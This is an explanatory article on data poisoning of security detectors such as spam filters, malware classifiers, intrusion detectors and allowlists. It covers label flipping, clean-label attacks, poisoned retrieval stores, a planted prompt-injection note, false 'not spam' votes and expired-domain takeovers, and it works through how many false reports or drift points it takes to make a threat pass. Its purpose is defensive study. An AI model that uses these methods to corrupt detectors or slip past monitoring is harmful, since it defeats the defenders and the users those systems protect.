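# Data poisoning that teaches AI systems to treat threats as trusted

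## How detection systems decide what is safe, and what poisoning changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an AI system learns from or looks things up in, so that the system's later answers serve the attacker. In computer security, attackers most often want the answer "benign", the label for inputs classified as harmless. Spam filters, malware classifiers and intrusion detection systems (which monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in) are all detectors, which sort inputs into malicious and benign. A false negative occurs when a detector labels a malicious input benign, and a false positive occurs when it flags a harmless one.

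A detector can base its decision on what it learned from past examples or on reference data, which it looks up when it makes the decision. Reference data includes reputation scores, threat reports, records of earlier cases, and allowlists, which name the addresses, files or senders that a system lets through or checks less. Many products use both learned rules and reference data. An attacker who can corrupt either may be able to make the system trust a threat. The two kinds of corruption behave differently, and a defender who confuses them will look for the damage in the wrong place.

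### Learning from labels

Intrusion detection systems traditionally ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) explains that researchers turned to machine learning because such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion. In supervised learning, engineers collect many past examples and label each one. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x describes the input and y is its label. A training algorithm then finds the function f that best reproduces the labels by making the sum of the loss, ℓ(f(x), y), over all the pairs as small as possible. The loss is normally zero when f(x) matches y and never negative.

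That sum measures error against the labels, whether or not they are correct. If malware is labeled "benign", a function that accepts it has a lower loss, other things being equal, than one that catches it.

SpamBayes, a spam filter that had been downloaded more than 700,000 times by the time researchers attacked it, uses messages already labelled as spam or legitimate to judge new ones. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe the calculation in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. The filter breaks the header and body of each message into words and other fragments, and gives each one a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Raw scores range from 0 for a word found only in legitimate mail to 1 for a word found only in spam. SpamBayes pulls the scores of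 rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure".

A filter like this can judge a message that nobody has seen before because it has learned something about words. Barreno and colleagues contrast such a function with a lookup table that stores every training example with its label. The table makes no mistakes on the examples it holds but cannot classify a new one. An allowlist is this kind of table, and its narrowness is an advantage. People train detectors to classify new inputs, which means that a false label in the training data also affects how the detector classifies those inputs.

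### One address in three places

Suppose a hacker gets their network address, 203.0.113.7, marked as trusted. The effect depends on where the mark is recorded.

An allowlist entry for 203.0.113.7 takes effect the next time the system reads the list. Traffic from that address then passes, or gets fewer checks, whatever it contains. The entry covers only that address, so it doesn't help a hacker who moves to 203.0.113.8. If an administrator finds and deletes the entry, the special treatment ends at once.

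The hacker could put the false mark in the training data of a spam filter that works like SpamBayes. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the hacker's address appears only in the headers of 40 spam messages. The address has a raw score of 1, which drops to 0 if the hacker manages to relabel those 40 messages as legitimate. Poisoning training data by giving examples the wrong label is called label flipping. The filter keeps using the old counts until it is next retrained, which Nelson and colleagues suppose might happen weekly. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyber techniques, describes tainted models going into service as routine updates.

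The false labels also affect how the filter scores messages from other addresses. If a word appears in 100 of the spam messages, including all 40 of the hacker's, and in 10 legitimate ones, the relabelling lowers its score from about 0.91 to about 0.57. A similarly worded message from an address nobody has marked now looks less like spam. Repairing the filter in service requires updating or retraining it as well as correcting the 40 labels.

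Network traffic complicates the example, because some trained traffic classifiers never receive addresses. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deletes source and destination addresses, ports, timestamps and connection identifiers before classifying anything. Training such a classifier on the hacker's connections with the label "benign" cannot teach it that 203.0.113.7 is safe, but may teach it that traffic with those measurements is safe whoever sends it, which is arguably worse. If an AI system appears to trust a bad address, the more likely cause is reference data: an allowlist, a reputation score, or a threat feed (a shared stream of files, addresses or reports that organisations use to label what is malicious). A defender should find out whether the model receives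 addresses before examining its training set.

The mark can also sit in a document that a language model reads. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, for the closest matches to the case in hand and gives them to the model before it answers. This lets people change the information a system uses without retraining it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST. Attackers can do this too. Suppose the hacker plants an incident note that records 203.0.113.7 as the company's own vulnerability scanner. The note can do harm as soon as the search software has indexed it, but only if the search ranks it among the few documents that reach the model and the model accepts it over everything else it is given, including the suspicious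 traffic itself.

The scope of the note's effect is harder to predict than that of an allowlist entry. The note can affect the answer to any question for which the search retrieves it. That surely includes questions about 203.0.113.7, and may include questions about neighbouring addresses or scanning in general. Deleting the note keeps it out of future searches, and the model needs no repair.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

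A hacker who cannot touch any of this data can still disguise the attack. Evasion means altering a malicious input so that an unaltered detector misses it. For example, the hacker might route the attack through a rented server with a clean reputation, which leaves the reputation list as accurate as it was before. Nelson and colleagues draw the same distinction for e-mail, between traditional spammers, who modify the spam, and poisoners, who modify the filter. A defender facing evasion needs a better detector or better information to feed it. After poisoning, the defender has to find and remove the corrupted data, and even an undisguised attack may pass until that happens.

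Early work on spam filters did not always separate poisoning from evasion. At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a mail filter that learns from word counts. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls that the first attack, which added random words to a spam message, got only 0.04% of the modified messages delivered. The second put a remote image in each message to report whether it had arrived, and trained another filter on the results. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that could get spam through, though blocking remote images stopped it. People called this "poisoning", but it was evasion, because the added words disguised the messages. Also in 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, treated evasion formally as a game in which an adversary is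 penalised for altering malicious inputs and the classifier adjusts in response. The mathematical study of corrupted training data began earlier, with Leslie Valiant in 1985. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, whose preliminary version dates from 1988, studied an adversary with unlimited computing power who supplies a fixed fraction of the examples and knows the internal state of the learning algorithm. In security research, Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to the same year, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

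In 2006 Graham-Cumming also tried full poisoning, on a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. He sent it spam messages whose bodies each contained one random eight-letter word, and the filter correctly classified them as spam and learned from them. This type of filter estimates how typical a word is of spam by dividing the word's count by a total for all spam, so each junk message made the words that really do indicate spam look slightly rarer in it. After 341,700 such messages, the filter missed 101 of 3,417 real spam messages, and the share it caught had fallen from 99.80% to about 97%. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, which seems right, but it worked even though every label in the poisoned data was correct, so checking labels would not have revealed it. This is called clean-label poisoning, and it matters wherever attackers can submit samples that somebody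 else labels, such as a malware-analysis service that accepts files from anyone.

Systems built on language models also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows them as though they came from its operator. The planted note about the company's scanner is poisoning because it contains a false fact and no instructions. A note containing an instruction to classify the next connection as harmless would be prompt injection, even if every factual statement in it were true. One document can contain both false facts and hidden instructions.

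Researchers use the term "poisoning" in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as attacks at the training stage, yet they also call the corruption of a retrieval store "knowledge base poisoning" and list it as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which is injection through outside material rather than the user's own input. Apurba and colleagues separate retrieval poisoning from prompt injection. Their distinction is more useful to defenders, because a filter that looks for commands will pass a document that contains only false information.

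### What the attacker wants, and how to count it

Poisoning can have aims other than getting a threat accepted. Barreno and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which make a detector classify intrusions as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the detector becomes useless. The main experiment of Nelson and colleagues was an availability attack. They added messages full of everyday words to SpamBayes's training data, correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misdirected so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on.

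The poison rate, the share of training records or stored documents that the attacker controls, was therefore about 1%. That figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were very long. At a poison rate of 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a defender who counted words instead of messages would have noticed the attack.

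False alarms can help a spammer indirectly, because a user who gives up on the filter sees all the spam. Nelson and colleagues also point out that attack messages labeled "legitimate" could be more powerful and put spam directly into the inbox, though their experiments did not use any. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning, which ruins the detector as a whole, usually shows up in the standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a few chosen inputs and can leave everything else mostly the same, so it may barely affect those figures.

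Two measures show the difference. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs not prepared by the attacker that the detector classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's prepared malicious inputs that the poisoned system accepts as benign. The counts below are from a hypothetical test of 10,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Accepted as benign | Flagged as malicious | Correct verdicts |
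|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, benign | 9,500 | 9,475 | 25 | 9,475 |
| Ordinary, malicious | 450 | 25 | 425 | 425 |
| Malicious, prepared by the attacker | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,550 | 450 | 9,900 |

Overall accuracy is 99%, clean accuracy is 99.5% (9,900 out of 9,950), and the attack success rate is 100%. A defender who does not know about the attack normally has a test set with none of the attacker's inputs, and so sees only the 99.5%.

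The tester should also run the same 50 inputs through a copy of the detector trained on clean data, to get a baseline for the attack success rate. If that copy also accepts 40 of them, most of the apparent success is evasion, and cleaning the training set will not help much.

Overall accuracy is misleading even without an attacker, because malicious inputs are rare. In the traffic collection that Apurba and colleagues use, 97.47% of about 3.5 million connections are benign, so a program that labels every connection benign is 97.47% accurate but detects no attacks. Of the three models they trained for comparison, the only neural network did this. They therefore rely on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed detections and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The network's macro F1 across ten classes was 0.0987. Macro F1 is a much better measure of ordinary performance,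 but it does not reveal targeted poisoning either, since the detector in the table scores about 0.94.

Theoretical work supports this. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates a result from Kearns and Li that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate much below the share of training examples an adversary corrupts. If an attacker controls 1% of the data, the lowest error rate an algorithm can guarantee is around 1%. Many operators would accept that rate if the errors were random, but the result limits only the total, and the attacker cares about which inputs the detector gets wrong. The 50 accepted inputs in the table make up 0.5% of the test.

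## Finding out who can write to the labels and lists

Targeted poisoning barely changes the usual test scores, so a defender has to start with the data. The first step is to find out who can cause each mark that means "benign" or "trusted". Most research skips this step. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers in a vast literature assume an attacker can change the training data, then study how much harm follows. They instead investigated whether an attacker could change the data in the first place.

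People who don't have permission to edit a training database may still be able to add labels to it. Suppose only three engineers can edit the table used to train a malware classifier. Each night, a script copies files into the table from a shared scanning service and labels a file "benign" if no antivirus engine flagged it. Anyone on the internet can upload files to that service, so anyone whose file isn't flagged can add a "benign" row. The engineers will discover this only if they trace the label from the row back to the script, the engines' verdicts, and whoever uploaded the file.

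It also matters whether an outsider chooses the label or only the content. A user who presses "not spam" chooses the label, while a file that someone uploads is labeled by scanning engines. Even then, an uploader who knows how the engines work can often influence the label.

The table below lists the common routes. A defender can use the last column to record the actual feed or product, roughly how many outsiders can reach it, and who could find and undo a bad entry. The delays are rough estimates and worth replacing with measured ones.

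| Route | Who can write | What an attacker controls | Delay before it acts | Record it leaves | In your system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files sent to a shared scanning service | Anyone who can upload | Content; sometimes the label, indirectly | Days for copied verdicts; next retraining for a model | File, upload time and each engine's verdict; the uploader may be anonymous | |
| "Not spam" reports | Any account holder, including bots in hijacked accounts | Label; also content, if the attacker sent the message | Possibly at once for a reputation score; next retraining for a model | Account, message and time | |
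| Analysts closing alerts | Analysts, and anyone with a stolen analyst account | Content from outside; label with a stolen account | At once for a rule that silences the alert; next retraining for a model | Name, time and reason, if the software keeps them | |
| The model's own verdicts | Anyone who can send the system an input | Content; also the label, whenever evasion works | Next retraining | The verdict, with no person behind it | |
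| Public datasets | Maintainers and contributors | Content, label or both | Next download | Version history and file hashes, if the maintainer publishes them | |
| Paid annotators | Annotators and their supervisors | Label | Next retraining | Annotator's identity for each label, if the contract requires it | |
| Web pages collected for training | Site owners, buyers of expired domains, editors of open sites | Content; usually not the caption or label | Next download or snapshot | None, unless the collector kept a copy or hash | |
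| Rankings of popular sites | Anyone who can generate enough traffic or links | Rank, which serves as the label | A day to several months | Daily lists, if someone archives them | |

A retrieval store also needs a row, because anyone whose document gets indexed can write to it. An AI assistant's memory needs one too, because a web page may plant an entry there that promotes the page's owner.

### Files that antivirus engines label

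Google's VirusTotal service runs each submitted file past many antivirus engines and shares the verdicts with security companies. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues note that malware classifiers rely heavily on such verdicts for their training labels. Antivirus companies sometimes copy each other's verdicts, so a rule that five engines must agree gives little protection if four of them follow the fifth. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab presented an experiment on this in January 2010. According to a Reuters investigation of August 2015, it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious, and within a week and a half, up to 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says it uploaded 20 files, all of them clean, and published the experiment to draw attention to the copying.

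Real attackers exploited the same trust between companies. In March 2013 many customers called Microsoft because its antivirus program had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted bad code into a copy of a legitimate printer file, Microsoft had ruled the copy malicious, and the original looked so similar that the program quarantined it too. Over the next few months his team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad. Avast found altered network drivers, and AVG's former technology chief said that bad samples had come in waves, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013. Kaspersky Lab said it was attacked in November 2012.

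Named people at several companies confirm those attacks, all of which made safe files look dangerous, but who carried them out has not been established. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had run a sabotage campaign against its rivals. Kaspersky denied this, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer files.

The mutated samples on VirusTotal are harder to interpret. *Case Studies Page* (2020), part of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, says that researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that the samples were variants of one original, made with a code-rewriting tool. Several antivirus companies labelled the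 variants as that ransomware, although most of them would not run.

The uploads happened in the wild, but the idea that anyone meant them as an attack on a model is only a suspicion. *Case Studies Page* says the samples poisoned the data that models learn from, but it names no model whose verdicts changed and gives no motive. Somebody may just have been trying out the tool. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account almost word for word and credits McAfee, so it isn't independent evidence. If this was poisoning, it filled the malicious class with broken files, which is very different from getting a model to accept ransomware.

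Lan and colleagues have since demonstrated a deliberate version. They embed small malicious patterns in harmless apps so that antivirus engines flag the apps. The false labels then contaminate the training data for malware classifiers, again making safe things look dangerous.

If every engine misses a new piece of malware on the day someone uploads it, a classifier that collects its labels that day learns to treat the malware as benign. An attacker can also upload harmless files that carry a hidden marker and let the engines label them correctly.

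### Votes from users

Mail providers let recipients correct the spam filter, so spammers who control mailboxes can influence it too. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on spam sent to hijacked accounts. The filter then recorded that spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' network addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

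Google had the same problem several years later. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Both accounts describe real attacks that aimed to make threats look safe. Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers tried this, but he gives no figure for the false reports or for any extra spam that reached inboxes, so it is weak evidence that the attacks worked.

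A false vote may take effect well before the next retraining. *Spam-resistance of different systems* (Perrin, 2014) summarises a mail filter that scores each message by the reputation of its features, such as the sender and the links, and adjusts those reputations using recipients' feedback and its own scores. Reputations are reference data, so a defender who removes false votes from such a system's training set must also correct the reputations.

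People also use feedback against harmless things. Bursztein writes that in 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the score of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores.

### Analysts, annotators and the model itself

In many companies, when a security analyst closes an alert as a false alarm, the software labels the event as benign. An outsider can influence that decision, for example by setting off the same harmless alert every day until the analyst closes it out of habit. An intruder with a stolen analyst account can apply the label directly. *Case Studies Page* contains no example of either method. Both are easier to trace than most poisoning if the software keeps the analyst's name and reason.

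Shared threat reports also depend on analysts' judgement. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who produce such reports, and found that they work largely by hand. Thirteen said they had difficulty separating malicious indicators from noisy attack data. Some of that data comes from the attacker's own activity, which gives the attacker some influence over what the analyst records. Three recent language models given the same job found only a fraction of the indicators present. An indicator missed at this stage never reaches the feed, so the address or file it describes continues to look harmless.

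Vasan and colleagues also cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. An entry that a defender receives through three feeds may therefore come from one author, so it is worth asking each supplier where its entries originate.

Paid annotators choose labels directly. If a buyer can't see who assigned each label, they can't isolate one dishonest annotator's work and may have to discard the whole batch.

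Some models learn from labels assigned by software. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, describes a spam model that trains on message headers labelled with the verdicts of the company's anti-spam engine. This saves a lot of manual labelling, but an attacker who evades the engine can also poison the model. A message the engine misses enters the training set as legitimate mail, and the next model learns to accept others like it. The attacker only needs to be able to send e-mail. Checking the stored label later won't reveal the mistake, because the label is the engine's original verdict.

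### Web pages that change hands

Many large public image datasets are published as a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses. The content at an address can change without any change to the list. When a domain registration lapses, anybody can buy the name and serve something else at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who later downloads it see different things.

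Researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of captioned images each. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released in August 2022. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and by then domains hosting 0.1% of its images had expired and were on sale for less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering them with an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

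The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, but can still carry out the attack by replacing images whose existing captions suit it. The researchers did this to 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of attempts. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

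This demonstration touched no public data. The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M, which has 3.3 million images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images, and its new owner was only serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less conclusive. About 183 million of the dataset's images, roughly 45%, had changed in some way by August 2022, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack.

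Attackers buy expired domains to exploit the trust that others still place in them. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on real attacks that used defunct banking domains, and domains that had hosted shared JavaScript code, to serve malware or steal users' data. These attacks make threats look safe, so they matter for allowlists. An entry for a supplier's domain may have been correct when an administrator added it, but it benefits whoever owns the domain now. A defender should record the owner at the time of listing and check for changes.

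Sites that anyone can edit have a related weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time an edit to land just before the article is copied. The false text stays in that snapshot permanently, and a defender who checks the live article after volunteers have fixed it will find nothing wrong.

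### Popularity as a sign of safety

Some systems assume that popular sites are harmless. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2018) reported in *Tranco* that Quad9, a service that blocks dangerous domains, was exempting every domain on the Majestic ranking. They also found that 19 of 133 recent security papers that used the Alexa ranking treated it as a source of benign sites. Trusting popularity in this way was unwise even without an attacker, since Google's Safe Browsing service flagged 2,162 of Majestic's million domains on a single day in May 2018.

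The researchers then tried to push harmless test domains of their own into four rankings.

| Ranking | What the provider counted | What the researchers achieved | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, browser extension | Page visits by users of the extension | A place in the top million with one forged visit; rank 370,461 with twelve | Appeared after a day, gone the next |
| Alexa, tracking script | Visits to subscribing sites | Rank 28,798, with subscriptions from $19.99 a month | First rank after 21 days |
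| Cisco Umbrella | Distinct network addresses that looked up the domain | About rank 200,000 with 1,000 addresses | One day's traffic counted for two days |
| Majestic | Networks with a page linking to the domain | A place in the top million for about $500 | Two and a half months of buying links; the rank lasted over two months more |
| Quantcast | Visitors in the United States | No rank, after more than a month of forged visits | None |

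Only about a fifth of the attempts through Alexa's extension succeeded, but the price is low enough that an attacker can try again. The experiment shows that a malicious domain could have got onto any allowlist that copied one of the first three rankings, though not that any domain did so by this method.

Amazon has since retired Alexa's list, but another ranking has shown the same weakness. In early November 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that domains belonging to Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers, cameras and similar devices, had repeatedly overtaken Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in Cloudflare's public ranking. Cloudflare ranked domains by the number of lookups, and in October the hacked devices had switched from Google's domain lookup service to Cloudflare's. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thought the attackers were "maybe" trying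 to influence the ranking, but also attacking the lookup service. Malicious domains did therefore reach the top of a trusted list in practice, but the motive is uncertain, and the report names no system that let the domains through because of their rank. Cloudflare hid the names on its web page, but for a time its downloadable file still listed an Aisuru domain first, and an automated allowlist would more likely use the file.

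Le Pochat and colleagues had proposed a ranking that is harder to manipulate, called Tranco, which combines several providers' lists over 30 days. They estimated that reaching a given rank in it takes at least four times the effort. Cloudflare's ranking is now one of its five sources. The standard method gives a domain 1/*r* points for each day at rank *r* on each list. If that method weights the five lists equally, a domain that spends seven days at the top of one list and appears nowhere else collects 7 points in a month, about the same as the 7.1 points for a site that ranks 21st on all five lists every day. Averaging would then offer little protection against a botnet that can reach first place. Tranco's optional filters, which drop domains that appear on only one list or for only a few days, would offer more. The researchers also suggested counting only traffic from ordinary internet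 providers, but this would not have stopped Aisuru, because many of its hacked devices are in homes and offices served by AT&T, Comcast and Verizon.

### How often this happens

Few poisoning attacks have been publicly confirmed. *Case Studies Page* lists eleven cases, and two are poisoning: the VirusTotal samples and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its launch in 2016. At least six of the others involve evasion. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. The two reports of "not spam" voting are the strongest evidence of attacks that corrupt a detector's labels to make threats look safe. Both come from mail providers large enough to see the pattern across many accounts.

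Attacks may be more common than the short list of known cases suggests. *Case Studies Page* says that machine learning systems in production have "little to no logging and alerting". Without a record of where each label came from, a victim who finds malware that the detector accepted will probably blame an ordinary mistake or evasion. Security executives told Reuters that even the attacks on antivirus companies were hard to measure, because false positives have many causes and companies often catch them after only a few customers are affected.

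The record probably also underrepresents attacks that make threats look safe, because they are less likely to be discovered than attacks that make safe things look dangerous. Microsoft learned of the doctored printer files because customers called about broken printers, but customers don't call to complain when a detector quietly lets something through.

Victims who do notice an attack may say little about it. Antivirus companies discussed the false-positive attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, almost two years before the Reuters investigation. Batchelder had told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he thought fixing the weakness mattered more. Le Pochat and colleagues told all four ranking providers what they had done and sent them lists of the test domains to remove. Two replied with statements about the value of their rankings, Cisco closed the report without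 comment, and Quantcast did not answer. None removed the domains.

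## How false labels and slow drift move a detector

An attacker who can write to a detector's data must still write enough records to change a decision. How many depends on how the detector turns records into decisions. For the simplest detectors, a defender can calculate the number by hand.

### Voting an address block clean

Suppose a mail gateway keeps a reputation score for each block of network addresses. Users and partner companies report connections from the block as malicious or benign, and the gateway estimates the probability that the next connection is malicious as

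(malicious reports + 1) / (total reports + 2).

The added 1 and 2 prevent a single report from determining the score. A block with no reports scores 0.5, and one malicious report raises the score to 0.67 instead of 1. SpamBayes similarly pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value. The calculation that Nelson and colleagues give reduces to the formula above if the preset value is 0.5 and counts as much as two messages, and the training set has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

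A block with 40 malicious and 2 benign reports scores 41/44, or about 0.93. Each false "benign" report adds one to the denominator only. After 38 of them the score is 41/82, exactly 0.5, and the 39th lowers it to 41/83, about 0.494. If the gateway blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more, the attacker's traffic now gets through, because benign reports outnumber malicious ones.

The price changes a great deal with the threshold.

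| Rule the gateway follows | False "benign" reports needed |
|---|---:|
| Block at 0.9 or above | 2 |
| Block at 0.5 or above | 39 |
| Skip further checks only below 0.15 | 230 |

The number of false reports needed also depends on the block's history. The score of a newly rented block with three malicious reports and no benign ones falls below 0.5 after only four false reports. An attacker who can alter stored reports, instead of just adding new ones, needs to flip 20 for the older block, because each flip lowers the malicious count without increasing the total. Some of the benign reports may be true, since harmless neighbours in the same block share its score.

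The attacker has to keep submitting false reports, because every new victim who reports the block as malicious cancels one of them. A limit on reports per contributor makes the attack harder still, provided that contributors can't easily open new accounts.

### Moving a learned boundary

A trained classifier learns a boundary in the space of features it measures, such as the functions a program calls or the length of a connection, and labels everything on one side malicious, rather than keeping a separate tally for each address or file. Flipped labels in the training data move that boundary, and where the mislabeled examples lie in that space matters at least as much as how many there are.

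Suppose a training set contains 1,000 malicious files, in 20 malware families of 50 similar files each, and an attacker can relabel 40 of the files as benign. If the attacker picks them at random, each family has about two false labels and 48 correct ones. If all 40 come from one family, 80% of that family is labeled benign, and a classifier flexible enough to treat the family separately will get the lowest training loss by classifying the whole family as benign. The other 19 families keep their correct labels, so the overall detection rate falls by about 5 percentage points at most.

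Another reason random flips are weak is that they partly cancel when they go in both directions. A malicious file labeled benign pushes the boundary one way, and a benign file labeled malicious pushes it back.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines the two cases formally. Under random classification noise, each label flips with probability η, which is less than one half. Under malicious classification noise, η is the probability that an adversary gets the opportunity to tamper with a label, and the adversary then chooses the label, taking earlier examples into account. Someone with write access to the training table is more powerful than this adversary, because they don't depend on chance for the opportunity to tamper and can pick all 40 files from one family.

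How the boundary moves depends on its shape. A support vector machine (SVM) computes a score f(x) for each input and classifies it by the score's sign, for example positive for malicious. Its training loss for one example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. A file far on the malicious side of the boundary, with a score of 3, has a loss of 0 under its true label and 4 under a flipped one. For a malicious file near the boundary, with a score of 0.2, flipping the label raises the loss only from 0.8 to 1.2. The distant file therefore influences a straight boundary much more, and several such files on the same side can tilt it. A curved boundary can bend locally instead, which limits the damage from distant flips but lets an attacker exploit it in other ways.

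Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, tested these effects by comparing four methods of choosing which labels to flip with simpler ones. Flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary worked rather well against straight boundaries but not against curved ones. On an artificial dataset with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of 200 training labels with their best method raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five real datasets, flipping 20% of the labels with the chosen methods brought the error close to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, while random flips hardly brought it to 30%.

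Those figures are close to a worst case. The simulated attacker knew the model and all its training data, and aimed to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. The real datasets included DNA and seismic data but no malware.

Attackers who want only one thing accepted can sometimes flip far fewer labels. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the training set, made it classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data, so the attacker flipped roughly one truck label in six. This minority probably sufficed because the rare trucks already had many more cars as neighbours. Malware families with few samples may be vulnerable in the same way.

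The classifier's overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Getting every truck wrong could lower it by only about 3 percentage points, but it did not drop at all, so the clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for something other than cars.

In other models, flipping labels has no visible effect until the flips reach a tipping point. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports label flipping against a small intrusion classifier built for a quantum computer and trained on data that included 1,134 attack records. The classifier still caught every attack in the test set when 5% or 10% of those records were relabelled as benign, but it accepted 38.7% of the test attacks when 15% were relabelled. The clean model's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the exact tipping point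 may mean little. But a defender who relabels 10% of the attack records as an experiment and sees no harm can't assume that 15% is safe.

An attacker may be able to carry out the concentrated flip from the example above without access to the training table, by fooling the antivirus software that supplies the labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) starts from the fact that antivirus engines and trained detectors draw the line between malicious and benign files in different places. It describes a tool that alters a piece of malware until antivirus software labels it benign, and then makes slight variants. A detector trained on these variants with the antivirus software's labels may then accept the original malware. The researchers tested this on 30 malware samples and eight detectors, with labels from either Microsoft Defender alone or 13 antivirus products, and report that targeted poisoning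 worked with Defender's labels.

The SpamBayes experiments of 2008 also show how effective it can be to target a single message. The messages full of everyday words caused false alarms on all kinds of legitimate mail, but had only a marginal effect on how the filter classified spam. In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tried to block one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words they expected to find in the bid. With 300 attack messages and a clean inbox of 5,000, guessing just 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. This was clean-label poisoning, since the attack messages really were spam.

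### Teaching an anomaly detector a new normal

Anomaly detectors don't need malicious examples to train on. They learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something is too different. Because normal activity changes, many of them keep learning while in service. An attacker can exploit this by sending activity that is slightly unusual but doesn't raise an alarm, waiting for the detector to learn from it, and then going a little further.

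The simplest such detector averages its n training points to find a centre, c, and accepts any new point within a distance r of it. If the attack lies 2r from c, the attacker has to move the centre by r towards the attack to get it accepted.

If the detector keeps all its past points, a new point x moves the centre to

c + (x − c) / (n + 1).

The detector rejects x if it is farther than r from the centre, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly r away in the direction of the attack. That moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The next point goes r beyond the new centre and moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points the total shift is

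r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n).

For a shift of r, the logarithm must equal 1, so i = n(e − 1). With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,718 points.

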